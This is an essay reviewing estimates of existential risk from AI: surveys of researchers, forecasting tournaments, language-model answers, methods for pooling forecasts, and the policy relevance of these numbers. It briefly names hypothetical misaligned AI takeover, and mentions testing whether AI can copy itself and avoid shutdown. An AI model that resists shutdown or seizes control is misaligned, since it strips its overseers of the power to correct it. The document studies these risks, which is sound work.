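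The sources give less detail about other well-known figures' estimates. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks, gave 10% to 20% on CNN in August 2026 and called all such estimates wild guesses. Scribner adds that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yudkowsky at above 95% and the AI researcher Yann LeCun at below 0.01%, with no outcome or deadline for either. It lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%, which leaves humanity a 1 in 1,000 chance of escape, while Scribner's figure for him is 99.99%, which leaves 1 in 10,000.

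Two people can give the same probability and hold very different views. Ord's 10% covers a hundred years and any existential catastrophe, including one that leaves people alive. Hubinger's 10% covers ten years and only the death of everyone. If Ord's risk were spread evenly over the century, about 1% would fall in the first decade, so their estimates for that decade would differ at least tenfold. If Hubinger's rate continued for a century, the total risk would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. But either of them may think the risk is spread unevenly, and nobody can convert one number into the other without knowing how. A single group's forecasts can vary just as widely. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives a 0.08% chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity by 2030 if AI progress is slow, and 10% by 2100 if it is rapid.

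In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) doubts that people should exchange these numbers at all. He recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock made vague experts accountable by tying each forecast to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction that way. Harford suspects that many forecasts are small talk or bids for attention, and worries that P(doom) distracts people from nuclear war and pandemics. Even an accurate number may be of little use. Harford describes planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't consider whether customers would want it in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles.

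That last criticism seems right. Carlsmith's premises are more useful to a government than his 5%, because each one describes something people could try to change. But a bare number is still informative. When a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%, we learn that not everyone building the technology thinks it is safe. We need surveys, rather than a handful of quotations, to learn how common the worry is, since journalists choose whom to quote and prefer striking figures.

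### People who work on AI risk

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. They included researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and university centres in Oxford and Berkeley, and people who had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four replied (Bensinger, 2021, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*).

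Both questions asked for the chance that the future turns out to be worth "drastically less than it could have been". The first asked about this happening because of "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", and the median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%. The second asked about it happening because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended, and the median was 30% and the mean about 40%. Individual answers ranged from about 2% to 98% on the first question and from about 2% to 96% on the second.

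Some of that spread comes from the wording. One respondent pointed out that "drastically less" would cover the destruction of the world but might also cover a wonderful future that could have been even more wonderful. Another answered 50% to the question about AI systems, but said the answer would be about 15% on a narrower reading. The medians therefore can't be read as estimates of the probability of extinction.

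Selection is a larger problem, because people who consider the risk negligible seldom make a career of reducing it. A survey of this field was therefore likely to produce high estimates. People with strong views may also have been more likely to reply, and Bensinger warned against drawing strong conclusions. Yet the answers were lower than he had expected. In 2017 he had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five of these organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim much like his question about safety research. Only 11 of the 19 respondents who best fitted that description (58%) did so.

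Clarke and colleagues had surveyed a similar group in August 2020 (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021), and 75 of 135 people replied. Their question covered existential catastrophe from AI whatever the cause, which should have raised the answers, but the median was 10%. The two surveys covered much the same field less than a year apart, yet their medians differ by a factor of two or three.

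### AI researchers in general

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, tried to avoid selecting people by their interest in risk. In October 2023 it wrote to around 20,000 researchers, who were everyone it could contact who had recently published at any of six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues released the results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which a journal published in October 2025. In its general question, AI Impacts asked how likely it is that advances in AI will wipe out humanity or disempower it in a "similarly permanent and severe" way. It randomly gave each respondent either this question or one of two variants.

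| Wording | Answers | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| General question | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Same outcome, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| General question, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The mean answer to the general question was 16.2%, more than three times the median, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. AI researchers disagree with each other almost as widely as the public figures do.

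The table also shows a higher median for extinction through loss of control of AI than for extinction from AI in general, although the first is one form of the second and so can't be more probable. No individual was incoherent, since nobody answered both versions, but random assignment should have made the groups alike. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

Changing the question format had a larger effect on the mean. Every respondent also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The worst category, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", again had a median of 5%, but its mean was 9%. That category is broader than extinction or disempowerment, and the question assumes that such machines will exist, so the mean should, if anything, have been higher than 16.2%.

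Such effects also appeared in questions that weren't about risk. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but didn't give the same chance for every occupation until 2116, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. They also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems, but AI systems already produce major results in mathematics. Grace and colleagues accept that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting.

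The median of about 5% is the most consistent result, but this may be partly because people use 5% to mean "small". In a separate study that Grace and colleagues cite, the public's estimates of AI risk differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked, and were far lower when the question included example odds of rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, and those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher answers, which suggests that unfamiliarity with small probabilities isn't the whole explanation.

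Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took the survey. Critics have suspected that worried researchers were more likely to reply, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports objections to the framing of the questions and to the survey's funding. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and that much of the money was spent on paying respondents to raise the response rate. Her best evidence is that respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, so enthusiasts for the subject can't be producing that result.

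People who find the subject silly might still have skipped the survey. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that about a tenth of non-respondents declined because of their opinions. If that tenth would all have answered 0%, and the other non-respondents would have answered like the people who replied, the median for everyone contacted would be roughly the 45th percentile of the answers received, which is still 5%. The assumption about the other non-respondents is the weak one, because AI Impacts could look up their demographics but not their opinions.

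AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and in October 2025 Grace wrote that the results were coming soon. In November 2026, researchers who needed a comparison were still using the 2023 answers. The best available survey of AI researchers is therefore three years old, and AI has changed a great deal since then.

Survey answers depend a lot on who is asked. In March 2026 Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) analyses the responses of the 89 people who answered AI Impacts' general question both before and after the event. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. These people had chosen to attend a talk about the book, and the question told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so the difference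 between their answers and the 2023 median of 5% is weak evidence that opinion has changed since then. The changes during the event are more informative. Of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs.

### Forecasters and language models

People chosen for their forecasting skill also disagree widely. In September 2022 Samotsvety (2022), the team whose record Alexander cited, published the views of eleven of its forecasters. Asked for the probability of "misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring pre-APS-AI catastrophe", they gave a combined 25%, with individual answers from 3% to 91.5%. The condition excludes futures in which another disaster comes before anyone builds the APS systems of Carlsmith's first premise. For existential catastrophe from AI, "conditional on AGI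 being developed by 2070", the combined answer was 38%, with individual answers from 4% to 98%. This second estimate is higher partly because it assumes that AGI arrives, and it also counts catastrophes other than a takeover.

Most of these forecasters had at least skimmed Carlsmith's report, on which the superforecasters' overall answer was 1%. The deadlines differ by thirty years, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. Samotsvety recruited some members through social connections, so it leaned towards effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and takes AI risk seriously. Among the five forecasters who hadn't been closely involved in the movement before joining, the combined answers fell to 14% and 23%, still far above 1%.

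Metaculus, a forecasting website, instead lets anyone open an account. In its post, Samotsvety gives the site's AI forecasts little weight because users have an incentive to make shallow predictions on many questions. The group guesses that fewer than a fifth of those who forecast on AI there have done work equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report. Open entry doesn't remove selection either. The forum post *is it so much to ask* notes that people more interested in existential risk are more likely to forecast on it. Its author trusts Ord's estimates more than those of any platform or survey.

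Language models appear to agree about existential risk from AI more than people do. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers AI Impacts' general question, word for word (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation of the human answers was five times that of the models' answers.

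This agreement is weak evidence about the risk. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of text, which probably include the published polls, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. A model that repeats a survey result provides no evidence beyond the survey itself. But Kauk found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher figures: about 13% at the top of the price range and 7% at the bottom. The difference could come from better reasoning or from different training.

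### Averages and odds

Anyone who wants one number from a group has to choose how to combine the answers, and the choice can matter more than the survey. Take three people with credences of 1%, 10% and 90%. Their average is 34%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds, which converts each credence to odds, multiplies the odds together and takes the cube root (for n people, the nth root):

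(1/99 × 1/9 × 9)^(1/3) = 0.216.

Odds of 0.216 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.216/1.216, or 18%. Samotsvety dropped the highest and lowest forecasts on each question and then used this method.

Averaging amounts to picking one of the three people at random and adopting that person's view, which is reasonable if any of them might be right and you can't tell which. It also keeps the group's probabilities coherent. Suppose two people both give catastrophe 50%, but one divides it into 1% extinction and 49% disempowerment, and the other reverses those figures. Averaging gives 25% for each outcome, which adds up to 50%. The geometric mean of odds, applied to each claim separately, gives 9% for extinction and 9% for disempowerment but 50% for one or the other, so a group that bet at those odds could be made to lose money whatever happened.

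The geometric mean of odds handles new evidence better than the average does, because the result is the same whether people update before or after combining their credences. Suppose the three people learn something that is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, so that each multiplies their odds by ten. Their credences become 9%, 53% and 99%, which average 54%. If they had averaged first and then updated the group's 34%, they would have reached 84%. The geometric method gives 68% in either order. It is also more sensitive to differences between small probabilities. If the most optimistic of the three had started at 0.01% instead of 1%, the original average would barely change, but the original geometric result would fall from 18% to about 4%.

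That sensitivity becomes a serious defect when someone answers 0%. A credence of 0% is odds of 0, and the geometric pool multiplies the odds together, so one such answer makes the result 0% regardless of the other answers, unless someone says 100%, which makes it undefined. AI Impacts received both answers. An analyst who wants a geometric pool must drop the zeros or replace them, and the choice of replacement can decide the result. For credences of 0%, 10% and 90%, treating the zero as 0.1% gives a pool of 9%, while treating it as one in a million gives 1%. Many people who enter 0% presumably mean "too small to bother with", and the survey doesn't record how small that is. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, finds that combining the same respondents' forecasts of when AI milestones will arrive also takes several judgement calls.

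Neither method removes an error that everyone shares. If the way people enter a field doubles the odds each of them gives, the geometric pool's odds also double and the average is too high, however many people respond. Neither method accounts for whether people who agree relied on the same evidence, either. Suppose two people start at 10% and each finds evidence that quadruples the odds. Each arrives at 31%, so both methods give 31%. That is right if they found the same evidence, but if they found separate evidence, someone who knew both pieces would be at 64%.

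The result of Alex Bates's essay *Dissolving AI Risk* depends heavily on the choice of method. Bates took Carlsmith's chain of premises, collected other people's estimates for each one, and had a computer combine them at random many times. This produced a wide spread of possible risks, most of them low. Bates summarised the spread with the geometric mean of odds and got about 1.6%, a third of Carlsmith's original figure.

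Critics objected to using the geometric mean of odds to summarize one person's uncertainty about which world they are in. If you think you are equally likely to live in a world where the chance of catastrophe is 1% or one where it is 50%, the rules of probability require your credence in catastrophe to be the average, 25.5%. The geometric mean of odds would give about 9%. There is a case for using it as a compromise between different people's estimates.

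Randomly mixing different people's answers creates a separate problem. It lowers the average estimate, because people who are pessimistic about one premise tend to be pessimistic about the others. If an optimist gives each of two premises 10% and a pessimist gives each 90%, their totals are 1% and 81%, which average 41%. Combining one person's answer on the first premise with the other's on the second adds two totals of 9%, which brings the average down to 25%. The effect grows with the number of premises.

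Bates acknowledged that the results hold only "under quite specific structural assumptions", but drew a practical conclusion that depends less on them. If the estimates describe a mixture of low-risk and high-risk worlds, finding out which kind we are in is more useful than refining the combined number. Bates thought the best early clue would be whether alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) turns out to be easy.

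## Forecasting tournaments, and whether the forecasts can be trusted for policy

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts useful for policy, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants, who disagreed about the biggest threats to humanity, were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. A person answering a survey can make up a probability in seconds and never has to defend it, but these participants argued for months and were offered money for accurate forecasts and persuasive reasons.

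### The 2022 tournament

The tournament had four stages, during which participants revised their own forecasts while working in teams. Each team wrote up the main arguments its members had made, and the organisers gave prizes for good explanations. The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar give these median forecasts for AI, where extinction includes any fall in the world's population below 5,000:

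| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people, by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| The same, by 2050 | 5% | 0.73% |
| The same, by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes extinction, by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| The same, by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| The same, by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' 3% comes from only 29 people, who also disagreed with each other. A quarter of them gave 0.25% or less, which is below the superforecasters' median, and another quarter gave 12% or more.

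Some of the gap between the groups came from disagreement about whether advanced AI would arrive at all. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI exists by 2070. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%, which was still six times the superforecasters' figure.

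The two groups were closer on how to allocate resources. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

Few participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no outcome will embarrass them soon. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones. This fits their explanation, but also a sincere belief that AI becomes dangerous only once it is far more capable. These participants also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts, which is stronger evidence for the explanation.

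### Why the two sides disagreed

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI read material and held discussions online and by video call over eight weeks. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

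The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many of those who changed their forecasts said the arguments weren't the reason.

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Both groups also expected AI to become very capable. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the concerned group gave 88%. They disagreed about what would happen next. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The sceptics also thought that killing everyone would stay difficult even for a very advanced AI. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics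 gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a broad set of bad outcomes that included extinction, a large fall in population and very low well-being.

The two groups disagreed because they used different parts of history as a guide. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived, as when humans wiped out large mammals on most continents.

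The institute also asked participants to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, participants expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by about 1.2 points. Most of the disagreement will therefore probably remain, whatever happens by 2030.

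### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

Tournaments normally reward accuracy with a proper scoring rule, under which people get the best expected score by stating their true credence. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If your credence is p and you report q, your expected score is

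p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest when q = p. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability you gave to what actually happened, and higher is better. It is also proper, but it punishes confident mistakes much more. Someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets a score of minus infinity and can never make up for it.

Neither rule can motivate a forecast about 2100, because the forecaster won't be alive to receive the reward. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) gave slow feedback as one reason ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk. The 2022 tournament instead used reciprocal scoring for questions that ran past 2030.

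*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a method in which organisers divide skilled forecasters into two separate teams and pay each person more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. If you expect the other team to work hard and answer honestly, your best guess at its median is your own best estimate of the truth.

But people can also agree without being right. In an example from the same paper, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same number. They might all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once everyone expects one of these answers, nobody gains by giving another. 500 million becomes the only stable answer if everyone knows that at least one forecaster always works hard, and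 if they all expect hard work to produce the same number. That second condition looks doubtful for AI extinction, since after months of work one group's estimate was 3% and the other's was 0.38%.

Karger and colleagues tested the method's accuracy with 1,284 participants from an online panel, who answered ordinary questions about the coming weeks, such as oil prices, the weather and Covid-19 cases. Some participants could win money by matching the forecasts of a group of superforecasters, and others by getting good Brier scores. The two groups were equally accurate on the main measure, but the first was slightly less accurate on a second measure. Both were more accurate than people whose prize didn't depend on accuracy.

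The better-known Covid policy study is weaker evidence. Two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters predicted how 13 policies would affect American deaths, and their rankings of the policies correlated at 0.83. The teams agreed, but their accuracy can't be checked directly because nobody can count the deaths that would have occurred under policies the country didn't adopt. Later research supported some of the rankings, including the teams' low ranking of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. It found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had ranked as the best single policy, though they were judging a stricter order than most American states imposed. Seven of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

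In the 2022 tournament, people with high reciprocal scores were less worried about AI. The median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, who were just five people. Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Reciprocal scoring rewards people for matching a group, so it favours those who already know how the group thinks, and superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. The scores therefore don't establish that the best forecasters see the least danger.

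### What happened to the short-range forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and one extending the current trend.

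Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each had assigned to what actually happened.

| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

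The forecasters expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper and carbon capture much more advanced than they turned out to be, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain why they underestimated AI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the best forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI solved one in September. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than AI experts did over the previous 18 months.

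This probably means the superforecasters' 0.38% is somewhat too low, since part of their optimism depended on AI arriving slowly. But they gave only 1% even on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070, so correcting their timing doesn't bring them to the experts' figure. The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants' short-range accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so the resolved questions give almost no help in choosing whom to believe about 2100.

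Experts do give higher estimates of the risk if AI progresses faster. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute asked a different panel in May and June 2026 about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. The median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a 10% chance if by that year it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Some of the less worried panellists expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before deaths came close to 10% of the population.

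Without either scenario, the panel's median was 5%. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament had given 12% for a very similar outcome, and AI then advanced faster than they expected. The institute asked different experts, which is the most likely explanation for the lower number and a reason not to treat either figure as the opinion of the field. Tetlock is also involved in a dashboard that takes the median forecast of four leading language models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the dashboard's September estimate for a catastrophe on this scale as 0.47% by 2030 and 12.3% by 2100.

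### The case against using the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should ignore the results of the 2022 tournament, even though they think it was the best exercise of its kind. They argue that a forecaster has no way to justify such a forecast to a sceptic, though they don't object to private individuals or companies using one.

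A car insurer can justify its estimates by counting accidents among similar drivers. These past cases are called a reference class, and choosing a different but sensible one might change the estimate by 20%. For human extinction from AI, people have suggested using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass casualties. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The disagreement between the sceptics and the concerned group supports their argument, since each side had a precedent and the precedents supported opposite conclusions.

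A good theory can support a forecast of something that has never happened. No asteroid has caused human extinction, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often a huge one occurs. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. Without one, we can judge a forecast only by the forecaster's record on other subjects, but an excellent record on elections wouldn't make us believe someone who said aliens would land within a year.

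Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the numbers to be too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in the AI safety community a high p(doom) can be a way to show commitment. They add that the logarithmic score penalizes underestimates so severely that it encourages uncertain forecasters to report the top of their range. This last argument is weak because, as they acknowledge in a footnote, a proper scoring rule rewards reporting the mean, which is also the right figure for weighing expected harm.

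Their political argument doesn't depend on whether the forecasts are too high or too low. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept. If it bans the open release of AI models, it owes the companies and users who lose out more of an explanation than a group of forecasters' median estimate of 3%.

### How many forecasts would expose an exaggerator

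Narayanan and Kapoor estimate how many forecasts it could take to distinguish an accurate forecaster from one who exaggerates small risks. Suppose that forecaster F always reports the true probability of an event, and forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they calculate that F would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G on the logarithmic score, and a trillion on the Brier score.

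These large numbers come from assuming that F and G answer different questions. Luck in which events happen then affects their scores far more than the 1% floor does. (Including constant factors raises the hundred million to about two billion.) But a tournament can give both forecasters the same questions. Their scores then differ only on questions with a true probability below 1%, and most of the luck cancels out.

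Write ε for the 1% floor and take a question whose true probability p is below it. If the event happens, F's score minus G's is ln(p/ε), which is negative, so F loses ground. If it doesn't happen, F gains about ε − p. F's expected lead on the question is therefore about

p ln(p/ε) + (ε − p).

Averaged over all values of p from 0 to ε, the first term is −ε/4 and the second is ε/2, so F gains ε/4 per question. The variance of the lead is approximately the average of p ln²(p/ε), which also comes to ε/4. After N of these questions F's expected lead is Nε/4, with a standard deviation of √(Nε/4). For a 95% chance of being ahead, the expected lead has to be 1.645 standard deviations:

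Nε/4 = 1.645 × √(Nε/4), so N = 1.645² × 4/ε ≈ 1,080.

This bias is detectable, contrary to the claim that it is "simply empirically undetectable". About a thousand questions are enough to detect it if all of them have true probabilities below 1%. In the original set-up, only one question in a hundred has a true probability that low, so F needs about 108,000 questions. For the Brier score, the same method gives about 800 questions in the first case and 80,000 in the second.

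A thousand long-shot questions about elections, storms and bank failures would show whether a forecaster exaggerates that sort of risk. The forecaster could still be wildly wrong about extinction from AI, and there aren't a thousand comparable events to test them on. Very small probabilities are also much harder to check than 1%. If each event has a 1% chance, a run of about 300 questions in which none happened would be surprising at the 5% level. If each has a one-in-a-million chance, the same test would take about three million questions. The 2022 tournament, by comparison, resolved 38 questions in nearly three years.

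### Whether policy can do without a number

Molly Hickman, who worked on the 2022 tournament and later joined Metaculus, replied that numbers are most useful for showing what would change people's minds. Suppose one person puts the risk at one in a million and another at 10%, and then an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person might move to one in a thousand, while the second, who had expected something like this, might move only to 10.2%. Policymakers can learn from this which events to watch for, even if they trust neither estimate. This makes forecasts worth collecting, but they don't show how much a government should spend.

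A reader commenting on the essay asked whether uncertainty also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's own position. They say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they know that. They want policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader wondered why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

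Refusing to give a number doesn't avoid the problem either. If a safeguard's benefits outweigh its drawbacks only when the risk is above 1%, a government that weighs the two and rejects the safeguard is acting as if the risk is lower. It could also reject the safeguard for another reason, such as a principle against restricting what people can publish.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom, because they are the ones relying on high estimates. This argument is persuasive against a ban with large and certain drawbacks, but less so against lighter measures, such as making companies report dangerous incidents. It also leaves out the harm that a wrong decision to do nothing would cause to people who never agreed to the risk.

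In 2024 they recommended that governments reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates. They also supported forecasting AI's effects on jobs and the economy, where forecasters can build up a relevant track record. The difficulty arises with a safeguard that is worth adopting only if the risk is above 1%. The tournament's AI experts would adopt it, but its superforecasters would not. Accepting only policies that are worthwhile at negligible risk means rejecting the safeguard, as the superforecasters would, without having shown that they are right.

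Legislators most need to know how much a particular law would change the probability of catastrophe, which even an agreed probability would not show. A 10% risk is no reason to pass a law that cannot reduce it. In a world of eight billion people, halving a 0.38% risk of extinction would save about 15 million lives in expectation, but nobody has shown that any proposed law would do that.
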